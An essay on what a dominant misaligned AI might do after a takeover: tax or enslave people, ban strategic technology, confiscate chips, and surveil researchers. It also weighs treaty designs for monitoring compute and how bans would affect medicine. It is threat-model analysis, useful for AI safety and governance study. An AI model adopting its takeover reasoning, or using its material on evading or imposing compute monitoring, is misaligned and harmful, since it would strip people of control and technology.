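Suppose taking everything at once gives the AI 100 (*S*) now and 10 (*s*) in each later period, while taxing people gives it 40 (*T*) every period. The AI values each period at *δ* times the one before, and it will choose the tax if *δ* is at least two thirds. At 0.9, taxing for ever is worth 400 to it and taking everything at once is worth 190. It never buys zinc, because it can collect zinc as tax without paying. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. Such an AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, if this persuaded people to produce more. If it enslaved people, it might still provide healthcare and education to keep them productive.

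The model suggests a reason to permit technology, although Thompson does not discuss a ban. People produce more with computers than without them, so an AI that taxed their output would lose income if it took the computers away. If a ban halved the tax in the example from 40 to 20, an AI that lived entirely on the tax would lose half its wealth. It would be foolish to give up that much to remove a 1.8% threat, the hypothetical figure used in the previous section for the period soon after a takeover.

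But in Thompson's monopoly case people have no moves, so they cannot use their income to build a rival. If they could, the patience that leads Thompson's AI to tax moderately would also make it willing to sacrifice a great deal of human output for a small gain in security. An AI with its own growing industry would lose human output only during the early years, and the main effect would be a delay. Greenblatt estimates that an AI delayed by less than a year would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A threat of 1.8% is at least 18 million times larger than that loss. Such an AI would spare the computers that its own supply chain needed and might ban most of the others.

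Thompson expects human work to stay valuable because of *comparative advantage*. Even if the AI were better than people at everything, its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft than for producing zinc. It would then gain by leaving the zinc to people, who have less valuable things to do with their time.

This works only while the AI is short of computing power or robots. After that, it could get more work out of the same energy by running AI minds. Shulman calculates that the 100 watts a human body uses could run five AI minds of human ability on hardware as efficient as the brain. Working all 8,760 hours of the year, the five together would put in more than 20 times the hours of a person with a full-time job. Soares makes the same point in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their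 atoms into a better trading partner.

The argument from comparative advantage might still hold in a weaker form. If the AI kept people alive for some other reason, it would be supporting them anyway, so any useful work they did would be a benefit, though a tiny one. An AI with hardware as efficient as the brain could replace a person's thinking using 20 watts, the same power that one equally efficient guardian would need. If a person's access to advanced technology meant they needed even one full-time guardian, their work would be worth less to the AI than the power used to watch them, unless they worked round the clock at the level of its best software.

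If human output is worth nothing to the AI, *S*, *T* and *s* are all zero and the AI no longer gains anything by restraint. Thompson argues that an AI that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, and that if its activities harmed them, they might be able to bribe it to stop. But they could bribe it only with something it wanted. Thompson also suggests that people could refuse to produce anything until the AI paid in advance. In that version of the model, though, the AI pays only if it gains more from trading with people than from ignoring them, and an AI with no use for their products would ignore them.

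A guest interviewed by Rob Wiblin described a similar future, in which a small group of "legacy humans" nominally own a vast machine economy but neither produce value nor make decisions. The guest thought it was unclear whether anyone would keep respecting their property rights, even though keeping them alive would take very few resources. Humans spared by a dominant AI would lack even the legal claim to the machines that the owners in this forecast still had.

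The economic incentive to permit technology would therefore be strongest in the early years, when the AI still needed human workers but could not watch everybody. By the time it could, it would probably have stopped needing their work. However, Shulman mentions that people could be useful to an AI for science or for trade with other powerful beings. An AI that wanted to learn how civilisations develop, or to show aliens that it had treated its creators well, might have a use for people who could still invent things.

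## How far a ban would have to reach

A dominant AI that decided to restrict human technology would need to forbid only *strategic technology*, meaning technology that people could use to build a rival or to damage the AI directly. How much else people lost would depend on how well the AI could tell strategic technology from the rest.

Several writers have designed bans of this kind, most of them for governments to enforce. Their plans show what a ban on superintelligence must cover, but governments have to win each other's consent and inspect each other's data centres, whereas a dominant AI needs nobody's permission. Governments would also be acting before a superintelligence existed, while spared humans would already have built one.

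### AI chips and large clusters

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. It would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need advance approval, and inspectors could pause the work. People could keep using older models, but could not retrain one with more than 10²³ operations.

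These limits are strict. Training with 10²⁴ operations costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, and calls its own limit a gamble.

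Inspectors cannot count operations on computers they do not know about, so the treaty also controls hardware. Anyone who owned a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. This is practical because the industry is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits.

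| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Treaty's target for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Scher and colleagues think investigators could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips, and probably one of 10,000, from its size, heat and power lines. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small. The treaty relies instead on such clusters being slow, since there would be many chances to notice a secret project that lasted two years.

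A dominant AI would be more likely to succeed than the inspectors. It could read every sales record and search any building. Chips it missed would wear out within several years, and if it controlled all the chip factories, nobody could replace them.

People might still try to train AI by linking many small clusters over the internet. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such training might produce. Barnett warns that a competent adversary might be able to hide the traffic.

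In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes much looser caps of 10²⁷ operations for everything that goes into an AI and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The training cap is 1,000 times MIRI's, and no AI had reached it when Aguirre wrote. The cap on running corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Companies would have to report any AI that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or ran at more than 10¹⁸ a second. Aguirre intends the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on legal liability and safety rules to control less powerful AIs. Even so, the thousandfold gap between two plans with similar aims shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins.

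### Research and stored models

Better algorithms let people train an equally capable AI with fewer operations, so a limit on hardware works only if research slows down too. The MIRI treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much easier to train, that spreads training across small sites, or that improves AI chips. It would permit AI for particular jobs, such as medical diagnosis. Developers approved to train an AI could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

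Research is much harder to detect than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Governments could interview the 5,000 regularly, and a dominant AI could watch a million specialists soon after a takeover. But a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new approach to machine intelligence, and they might not be among the people being watched.

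Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas recovering chips that have spread around the world is only difficult. A dominant AI would therefore have a reason to focus on hardware, which it can confiscate and which wears out.

A ban would also have to cover stored models. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, a country could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Governments would then have to monitor even the small clusters of chips that could run the model, which is much harder than controlling training.

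The MIRI treaty is meant to avoid this by halting AI development before anyone trains a dangerous model. A dominant AI would arrive too late for that. When it took over, several companies might have models almost as capable, and one of them might have earlier versions of the dominant AI itself. People who hid a copy of one of these models could try to retrain it to serve them. So a new dominant AI might need a stricter ban than MIRI's, covering even machines with only a handful of AI chips. The danger would fade if the AI kept improving, because the hidden models would fall further behind it.

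If a dominant AI let people keep capable models, they could also use them to help train new ones. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities but took only 3% as much computing to train.

### Brains, weapons and rockets

A *brain emulation* is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. It would not be an AI in the usual sense, but people could copy it and perhaps run it faster than a living brain, and it would start with human goals. To make one, people would have to slice and scan a brain, reconstruct its wiring and run the result on a large computer. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons,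 compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

In a 2008 roadmap, the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain's firing neurons in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Reproducing the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell as well would take 10²². Either simulation would need a large cluster, in addition to rooms full of microscopes, so an AI that controlled computing hardware would already have blocked it. Scher and colleagues' treaty allows restrictions on research into brain wiring and brain-inspired AI if either seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

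People might instead try to become more intelligent themselves, through embryo selection, gene editing or brain implants. Enhanced people might be better at designing a rival AI in secret. But genetic enhancement is slow, because a child needs about twenty years to become a researcher, and it depends on clinics and laboratories that the AI could inspect. The AI would have enough warning to watch the enhanced people instead of banning the tools, many of which also have medical uses.

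Weapons could threaten the AI even if it had no rival. Nuclear weapons could destroy data centres and power stations, which would matter most while the AI still had few of them. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors, watching more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and collecting data from over 1,400 cameras. This monitoring has not stopped every country that wanted a bomb, but it has let most of the world keep nuclear power and nuclear physics. An engineered disease would kill people but leave machines running, so it would threaten only an AI that still depended on human workers.

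Cyberattacks are different because an attacker needs only an ordinary computer. No inspector could recognise a hacker's laptop from the outside. An AI that feared such attacks could take away people's computers or secure its own software, and a superintelligence would probably find securing its software easier.

Spaceflight could put people beyond the AI's reach. A colony in the asteroid belt might build its own chip factories far from the nearest guardian, claim materials the AI wanted, or push an asteroid towards something the AI valued. Rocket launches are among the easiest human activities to spot, because satellites can detect the hot exhaust, so the AI could control large rockets without restricting most other technology. It would need to act before a colony could support itself.

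Any list like this would leave out technologies that nobody has invented yet. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) used a general rule instead. He proposed that people build a mildly superhuman AI to protect them from dangerous technology for up to 200 years. This "AI Nanny" would have worldwide surveillance, a huge force of robots, and a mandate to prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.

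Those other goals included helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods, and Goertzel's list of useful goods includes computers. The Nanny was therefore supposed to give people plenty of computers while preventing them from building anything that could overpower it. One critic asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it. Goertzel compared the task to supervising the projects of a room full of chimps as an intelligent person.

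A misaligned AI might adopt the same general rule because the rule helps with almost any goal, but nobody would have given the AI the generous rules. People might also create such an AI by trying and failing to build a Nanny. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Swimmer963, cites an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would require solving most of the problems of building a fully benevolent superintelligence.

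### Why a fixed limit erodes

A limit on operations that is safe in one year may be dangerous ten years later. Suppose training a rival takes 10²⁶ operations, and one chip can sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. That chip would need almost 8,000 years. Now suppose better algorithms reduce the number of operations threefold every year, which is the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. After ten years:

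*10²⁶ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations*

*1.7 × 10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ a second) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about seven weeks*

One person with one H100 chip could then complete in less than two months a task that had been possible only in a giant data centre. On an ordinary home computer it might take five to sixteen months, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

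The threefold rate may be too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to it, in which the computing required halves every six to eight months. But Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at an even higher rate by measuring how quickly developers find ways to match an existing level of capability with less computing, which is what people trying to rebuild a superintelligence would be doing.

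| Yearly fall in operations needed | Basis | Years until one chip could do the job in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 16 |
| 3-fold | Historical rate in the MIRI treaty | 10 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 5 |
| 50-fold | Top of Epoch AI's range | 3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's catch-up estimate | 3 |

Hardware improves too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. After a decade, the same money would buy nearly 14 times as much. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain for both reasons, and would let an international agency lower them.

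Trends like these cannot continue for ever, and the human brain gives a rough idea of how far they might go. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. That is about the speed of one H100, in line with Shulman's estimate. Carlsmith's method of counting what neurons and synapses appear to do gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

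At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years. The MIRI treaty would start to prohibit training at 10²⁴ operations, which 16 unmonitored H100s could perform in two years. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the brain's total is 10²², which the same chips could perform in about a week. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, the safe limit might be so low that an illegal project could fit in a garage.

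Nobody knows how to write such software, and Carlsmith warns that creating it may be very hard. The calculation also leaves out how evolution shaped the brain before any learning began. Scher and colleagues still regard the comparison with people as a warning, because today's AIs need far more data than a person does, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms exist.

The same comparison makes the fastest projections hard to believe. If the number of operations needed for training fell tenfold every year for ten years, it would reach 10¹⁶, about as many as one brain performs in ten seconds. Even the 1.7 × 10²¹ in the threefold example is only about twenty days of brain activity. Unless people began with a stored model, progress would probably slow before it reached either figure. But a smaller fall would be enough to make a limit like MIRI's unsafe. A fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would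 take two years at the tenfold rate and just over four at the threefold rate.

A ban on research would slow all this down, and a cap on hardware might do so by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: a new network design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more as training uses more computation. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Researchers with only small computers would gain less from such ideas and might not notice their value. Epoch AI's post calls the result suggestive but points out that it depends on a very long extrapolation from small experiments, and that better training data probably explains much of the progress.

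Slow progress would still matter to an AI that wanted its ban to last. If secret research reduced the operations needed by a factor of only 1.1 a year, then after about 115 years one chip could do the job in seven weeks. Human governments might regard a century's delay as a success, since MIRI wants its treaty to last only until people can build superintelligence safely. A dominant AI would have to stop the secret research almost completely, keep lowering its limit, or become so strong that such a rival no longer mattered.

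### Four possible ceilings

The dominant AI could set the technological ceiling at any level, but four levels cover most of the range. Each forbids everything the milder ones forbid.

| Ceiling | What the AI forbids | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-only ban* | Training of advanced AI, and research on it | Ordinary computers |
| *Computing cap* | AI chips, large clusters and unmonitored computers | Small, monitored computers |
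| *Computer ban* | All programmable computers | Simpler electronics, such as radios and amplifiers |
| *Industrial ban* | The electronics industry, and precision manufacturing that could rebuild one | Technology that needs neither |

Aguirre's plan is close to an AI-only ban, though it allows a good deal of AI. MIRI's plan falls between an AI-only ban and a computing cap, because people could keep large clusters if inspectors monitored them.

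An AI would extend a ban on AI into a cap on computing power if it could not tell what people were doing with powerful hardware. Scientists use large clusters to simulate weather and molecules, and a secret training project might look like one of these simulations. Stored models would give the AI another reason for a cap, since anyone with a few good chips could run one. A newly dominant AI would face both problems, and it could also use the chips it confiscated.

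A computer ban would make sense only if small computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues expect this to happen eventually if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate. They doubt that anyone could monitor all the world's consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. A misaligned AI might not share that moral objection. At the low end of Carlsmith's range of estimates, a games console from 2020 would be fast enough to run a mind as capable as a person's. If the AI thought people might find the right software, and it could not monitor billions of devices, it might take all of them away.

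A mind as capable as one person's would be little threat to a superintelligence. The MIRI treaty has to stop any AI that could defeat humanity or help build one that could, whereas a dominant AI has to stop only those that could eventually defeat or seriously damage it. It could therefore tolerate machines that a human government would fear. This is the best reason to doubt that a mature AI would ever need a computer ban.

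It would need an industrial ban even less. ENIAC, an early electronic computer completed in 1945 with about 18,000 vacuum tubes, performed about 5,000 additions a second. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take more than 400 times the age of the universe. An electronics industry at that level could not produce a rival, but the industry that developed from it could. The first H100s appeared 77 years after ENIAC. An industrial ban would make sense for an AI that did not intend to watch closely, perhaps because it had moved most of its activity elsewhere and wanted it to take people centuries to become dangerous again.

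Scher and colleagues discuss a similar trade-off. If governments destroyed all AI chips and closed the factories, a country that broke the treaty might take a decade or more to build what it needed, giving other countries far longer to intervene. They decided against this because they think inspectors can track chips and check how people use them, which lets the world keep the benefits of existing AI. They would end chip production only if monitoring and controls on smuggling failed.

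Monitoring could make a mild ceiling safe. Aguirre describes chips that can be located by timing their signals, that connect only to approved chips, and that stop working unless an overseer keeps renewing their licence. Scher and colleagues note that chips joined by slow cables can run an AI but cannot train a large one with the algorithms of 2025. A dominant AI that controlled the factories could build such limits into every chip people received. It could also keep the powerful computers in its own data centres and inspect each program people sent before running it. People might then have more computing power than they have now, but no computer they could turn against the AI.

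An AI that was only slightly more intelligent than people might not trust its own inspections that far. MIRI sets its limits well below the level it expects to be dangerous because nobody knows where that level is. An AI equally unsure about human ingenuity would leave a similar margin, which would further restrict what people could do with their computers.

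## What a ban on computing would do to medicine

A ban on computing could take away treatments already in use, damage the industry that supplies those treatments, or slow research on new ones. If only research stopped, medicine would stagnate, and people would keep the treatments available at the time of the takeover. If hospitals lost equipment or factories stopped making drugs, medicine would decline, and people would die of illnesses that doctors can treat now.

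If industry were damaged, patients would lose treatments after a delay. A hospital might keep a scanner running for ten years after the factory that made it closed, but someone with type 1 diabetes who ran out of insulin would usually die within days or weeks.

### What medicine uses computers for

A CT (computed tomography) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions and measures how much of each beam gets through. Each measurement reveals only the total density along one line, and a computer works back from the totals to the density at every point. Suppose a slice of the body consisted of four squares, with densities *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. Four beams might give:

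*a + b = 5, c + d = 9, a + c = 8, a + d = 3*

Adding the last two equations gives 2*a* + *c* + *d* = 11. Since *c* + *d* is 9, *a* must be 1, which makes *b* 4, *c* 7 and *d* 2.

Anyone could do this on paper, but a modern CT image has 512 × 512 squares, or about 262,000 unknowns. When the engineer Godfrey Hounsfield built a laboratory prototype in the late 1960s, a large computer took two and a half hours to turn 28,000 measurements into one picture.

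MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) depends on computers just as much. A strong magnet and radio pulses make hydrogen nuclei in the body give off radio signals, and the frequency of each signal depends on the magnetic field at that spot:

*frequency = 42.6 million cycles a second × field strength in teslas*

The scanner makes the field slightly stronger in some places than in others, so each place has its own frequency. The antenna picks up all the frequencies at once, and a computer has to separate them with a calculation called a Fourier transform to make a picture. Without computers, doctors would still have ordinary X-rays, which cast a shadow directly onto film.

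Neither kind of scanner needs a powerful computer by today's standards. The usual way to reconstruct a CT slice combines about 1,000 views in each of the image's 262,000 squares, which takes some 260 million additions. A scan of 300 slices takes about 80 billion. A personal computer doing 10 billion additions a second, about 100,000 times slower than one H100, would finish in eight seconds. So although a ban on computers would stop every scanner, a cap on computing power could leave them all working.

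Genome sequencing involves far more data. The most common machines read DNA in fragments of about 150 letters. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, and laboratories read each part about 30 times to catch errors, so sequencing one person's genome produces roughly 600 million fragments. Software finds where each fragment belongs by comparing it with a reference genome. A person placing one fragment a minute, day and night, would need more than 1,100 years. Short stretches are much easier. In 1977 the biochemist Frederick Sanger's team published the genome of a virus with 5,386 letters, which people could read by eye from marks on X-ray film.

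A good desktop computer can process one human genome in about a day. Under a computing cap, a hospital could still sequence a patient's tumour. But to find the genes behind common diseases, researchers compare the genomes of as many as 500,000 volunteers. Processing those would take 1,000 desktops about 16 months, so the cap would slow this research without ending it.

Protein structure prediction is the clearest case of AI helping medical research. A protein's shape determines which drugs will fit it. Laboratories worked out about 200,000 shapes by experiment in half a century. By 2022 AlphaFold, an AI made by Google DeepMind, had predicted more than 200 million from the proteins' chemical sequences. Its second version trained on 128 processor cores for about eleven days. Even running at top speed, they would have performed fewer than 10²² operations, the level at which the MIRI treaty would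 start requiring approval. A ban aimed at general-purpose AI could spare tools like this one, but a dominant AI might not trust people to train any AI at all.

Without computers, people would have to go back to working out the shapes of molecules by hand. Chemists fire X-rays at a crystal and calculate the arrangement of its atoms from the pattern that emerges. Dorothy Hodgkin's team worked out the structure of penicillin this way in 1945, using printed paper strips and punched-card machines. A typical protein would take far more calculation, because it has thousands of atoms and penicillin has only 41.

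Computers matter less to drug manufacture. Factories use them to keep temperature, acidity and oxygen steady, to inspect vials and to record what went into each batch. Simpler controls can do much of this. During the Second World War, American companies grew penicillin mould in deep tanks without computers and had made more than two million doses by D-Day. Antibody drugs would be harder to make this way, because living cells produce them and a small change in conditions can alter the product. Still, companies made the first ones in the 1980s with computers much weaker than a modern phone. The bigger problem would be converting every drug factory at once.

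Statistics for a small trial take a few minutes with pencil and paper. In Britain's 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, 4 of the 55 patients given the drug (7%) died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 others (27%). That gap is 2.7 times its standard error, a measure of how much such a gap varies by chance, so luck alone would produce one this large less than once in a hundred trials. The 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine involved about 1.8 million children, and its staff sorted the results with punched cards and tabulating machines. A dominant AI that banned computers would have to decide whether the ban covered such machines.

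Paper can also replace electronic medical records, but doctors would lose automatic warnings about dangerous combinations of drugs, and searching a million paper files for a rare side effect would be impractical. Switching back in a hurry is dangerous. In May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Ireland's public health service. Staff returned to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled appointments and radiotherapy, and the service took months to recover. A hospital in 1960 had X-ray film, filing clerks and staff who knew how to work without computers, and a hospital that lost its computers today would have very little of that.

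### What doctors achieved without computers

Many of the most important treatments in medicine are older than the computer or were developed with almost no help from it. Doctors in Toronto first treated a patient with insulin in 1922. Penicillin reached patients in the early 1940s. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to about 5,500 in 1957, two years after Salk's vaccine went into use.

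Surgery advanced too. In 1953 the surgeon John Gibbon repaired a hole in a young woman's heart while a machine pumped and oxygenated her blood. IBM engineers had helped build the machine, but it was not a computer. Gibbon's next two patients died and he gave up the operation, but other surgeons made it much safer within a few years. Surgeons had transplanted a kidney by the end of 1954 and implanted a pacemaker by the end of 1958. The first implanted pacemaker had two transistors, so a ban on computers would allow it, but a ban on industry would make it impossible to build.

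Life expectancy gives a rough idea of how far medicine could get without computers. In the United States it rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 69.7 in 1960, when few hospitals had a computer. It reached a record 79 in 2024, according to the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). The 2025 figure will probably be higher still, since Tsai (2026) reports in *Provisional Data* that the death rate fell by another 4.6%.

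These are averages based on the death rates of a single year. They do not follow real people through their lives, which would require many years of data, as Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) point out in *United States Life Tables, 2024*.

American life expectancy has risen by about nine years since 1960, and computing accounts for only some of that gain. Smoking fell from about 42% of adults in 1965 to little more than a tenth now, and cars have seat belts. Pills for high blood pressure and cholesterol came mainly from chemistry and from trials that needed only modest computers. Infant deaths have fallen from 26 per 1,000 births to fewer than six, partly because of better intensive care, which does rely on electronics. Much of the latest rise in life expectancy had little to do with new technology. CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024* attributes it to the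 fading of the COVID-19 pandemic and falling death rates from heart disease, cancer and drug overdoses.

People in Spain live about five years longer than Americans, although Spain has roughly half as many CT and MRI scanners per person. Scanners save lives, but people's habits and their access to ordinary care can matter more.

Medicine under a computer ban would still have advantages over medicine in 1960. People would know that smoking causes cancer, which drugs lower blood pressure and how to make vaccines that nobody had then. Once factories and hospitals had adapted, life expectancy would probably settle between 70 and 79. The years of adaptation could be much worse, especially if the ban also disrupted farming, transport and the electricity supply.

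The early gains do not prove that progress would continue without computers. Much of the rise before 1960 came from saving children from infections. Rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent, and cancer, dementia and ageing are harder problems.

### What each ceiling would leave

The table applies this to the four ceilings, from a ban on advanced AI alone to a ban on the whole electronics industry. It assumes that the AI enforces each ceiling as written and makes no exception for medicine.

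| Ceiling | Treatments in use | Industry that supplies them | Research on new treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only ban | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Continues, but without advanced AI |
| Computing cap | Scanners and monitors keep working on small computers | Keeps working, with some delays | Loses large simulations, and big genetic studies slow down |
| Computer ban | CT, MRI and most modern radiotherapy end; drugs, vaccines, X-ray film and much surgery remain | Must rebuild its controls, with serious shortages at first | Continues with the methods of the 1950s and today's knowledge |
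| Industrial ban | X-rays, pacemakers and ventilators also disappear as they wear out | Can make simple drugs and some vaccines, but little equipment | Limited to microscopes, basic chemistry and small trials |

The first two ceilings mainly threaten research, and the last two would cause medicine to decline. An AI-only ban would not stop medical progress, because people were finding new treatments long before advanced AI. But it would deprive medicine of AI's help, which might be very large. A computing cap would do the same and also slow some older methods.

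The difference between a computing cap and a computer ban matters most to patients. A ban would end CT and MRI, along with many more basic machines such as infusion pumps, blood analysers and modern pacemakers, which contain small programmable chips. Engineers could replace some of these chips with simpler circuits, but they would need time.

A real ban might not match any row of the table. As human governments have done, the dominant AI could exempt hospitals from a strict ceiling, or enforce a mild one so clumsily that medicine lost far more than the rule required.

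### Bans on research in occupied Japan and Germany

After Japan surrendered in 1945, the American-led occupation banned all research on atomic energy. Japan had four cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for nuclear physics experiments. Cyclotrons can also make radioactive tracers, which let biologists follow a substance through a living body. The research institute RIKEN owned two of the four, and the physicist Yoshio Nishina had built the first of these in 1937. Scientists used radioactive sodium and phosphorus from it to study metabolism, according to RIKEN's *About The Nishina Center*.

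In October 1945 Nishina asked the occupation authorities for permission to run a cyclotron for work in biology, medicine, chemistry and metallurgy. *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan* (Low, 2006) reports that they agreed, then withdrew permission after consulting Washington, and that the request itself led to the destruction of all four cyclotrons. Army engineers began to dismantle them on 24 November, even though the occupation's instructions exempted equipment suitable for civilian use. The physicist in charge at Kyoto protested in vain that his cyclotron had no military purpose.

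Low traces the order to the office of General Leslie Groves, who had run the American atomic bomb project. Groves had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the cyclotrons, and somebody apparently took this to mean destroying them. A newspaper report of the time, *Ordered from Above*, gave another reason, that Japan was not to do research on anything connected with war. The US Secretary of War later admitted that destroying the cyclotrons had been a mistake.

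The direct loss to medicine was probably small, because few laboratories worked with tracers, but it lasted for years. RIKEN did not complete its next cyclotron until 1953, and its magnet was the same size as the one Nishina had used in 1937.

The ban also led scientists to avoid any work that might seem to break the rules, although Low found no other research programme that ended because the occupation objected to it. A dominant AI could frighten people into giving up much more. For example, a neurologist who was unsure whether mapping part of a brain counted as a step towards brain emulation might choose a safer subject, even if the AI would have allowed the project.

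Doctors studying survivors of the atomic bombs faced a more direct obstacle. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945* describes a notice in which occupation headquarters required them to get permission for all future research and to stop printing papers for the time being. A doctor named Tsuzuki, who believed the research would lead to treatments, protested that survivors were dying as he spoke.

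The occupation authorities did learn from destroying the cyclotrons. Their soldiers had been unable to tell the machines apart and had mistaken other equipment at Osaka for a fifth cyclotron. Early in 1946 the Americans sent two physicists, Gerald Fox and Harry Kelly, to supervise research. Kelly stayed for four years and helped Japanese scientists rebuild their laboratories.

In Germany the occupying powers wrote a more careful rule. The Control Council's *Control of Scientific Research* (1946), also called Law No. 25, prohibited applied research on a list of military subjects and required a permit for research on a second list. Basic research with no military purpose stayed legal unless it needed installations so large or unusual that they would be valuable for military work. A limit on large computing clusters would similarly restrict the equipment and leave most of the science unrestricted.

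The lists made exceptions for medicine. Germans needed a permit for applied research on radioactivity, for example, unless its purpose was medical. They could develop radiation that destroyed living matter only for medicine or public health, which allowed research on treating tumours.

Medical laboratories still faced close supervision. Only authorised establishments could do research, and inspectors could visit them. The Control Council (1946) required a technical report every four months, with enough data for a competent person to verify the results. Each report had to list every project's funding, possible uses and person in charge. Laboratories also had to register their staff and give written notice before starting many kinds of permitted work. The law did not punish scientists merely for having worked on weapons, so they could move to peaceful subjects. Anyone who broke the law could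 go to prison, and the penalty in serious cases was death or hard labour for life.

Laboratories did file these reports, and CIA's *Research Establishments* lists a set of them from the American zone for 1946 to 1948. It is harder to judge how much research the rules prevented, because German medicine had lost many of its best scientists to Nazi persecution and would have struggled in bombed and impoverished cities under any law. Law No. 25 is good evidence that an enforcer can write a medical exception into a ban on strategic technology, but weak evidence that such an exception works.

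### Iraq's hospitals under import controls

The sanctions on Iraq come closer to a computing ban, because they kept computers out of hospitals. The United Nations Security Council imposed them in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and they lasted until 2003. Medicine was exempt from the start. For most other goods, Iraq needed approval from a committee, and any member could put a contract on hold. Members often did this for *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

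MERIP's *The Enduring Lessons of the Iraq Sanctions* (2020), by Joy Gordon, an ethicist and severe critic of the sanctions, explains how this undermined the exemption. The committee let in medicines but blocked the refrigerators and trucks needed to keep them cold. It approved a water treatment plant but not the generator to run it. It blocked medical textbooks and nearly all computer equipment, including computers for hospitals. Gordon attributes 90% to 95% of the holds to the United States.

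By early 2001, goods worth $3.1 billion were on hold. The United Nations (2001) found that Iraq's health facilities and medical warehouses all lacked computers good enough to manage their supplies, which made it harder to track where drugs were and when they expired. Patients went without some medicines for diabetes and heart disease. Iraq's drug factories were running at about a quarter of capacity because their machines were obsolete and they were short of spare parts and raw materials. They supplied 6% of the market, but at full capacity could have met 35% of the country's needs.

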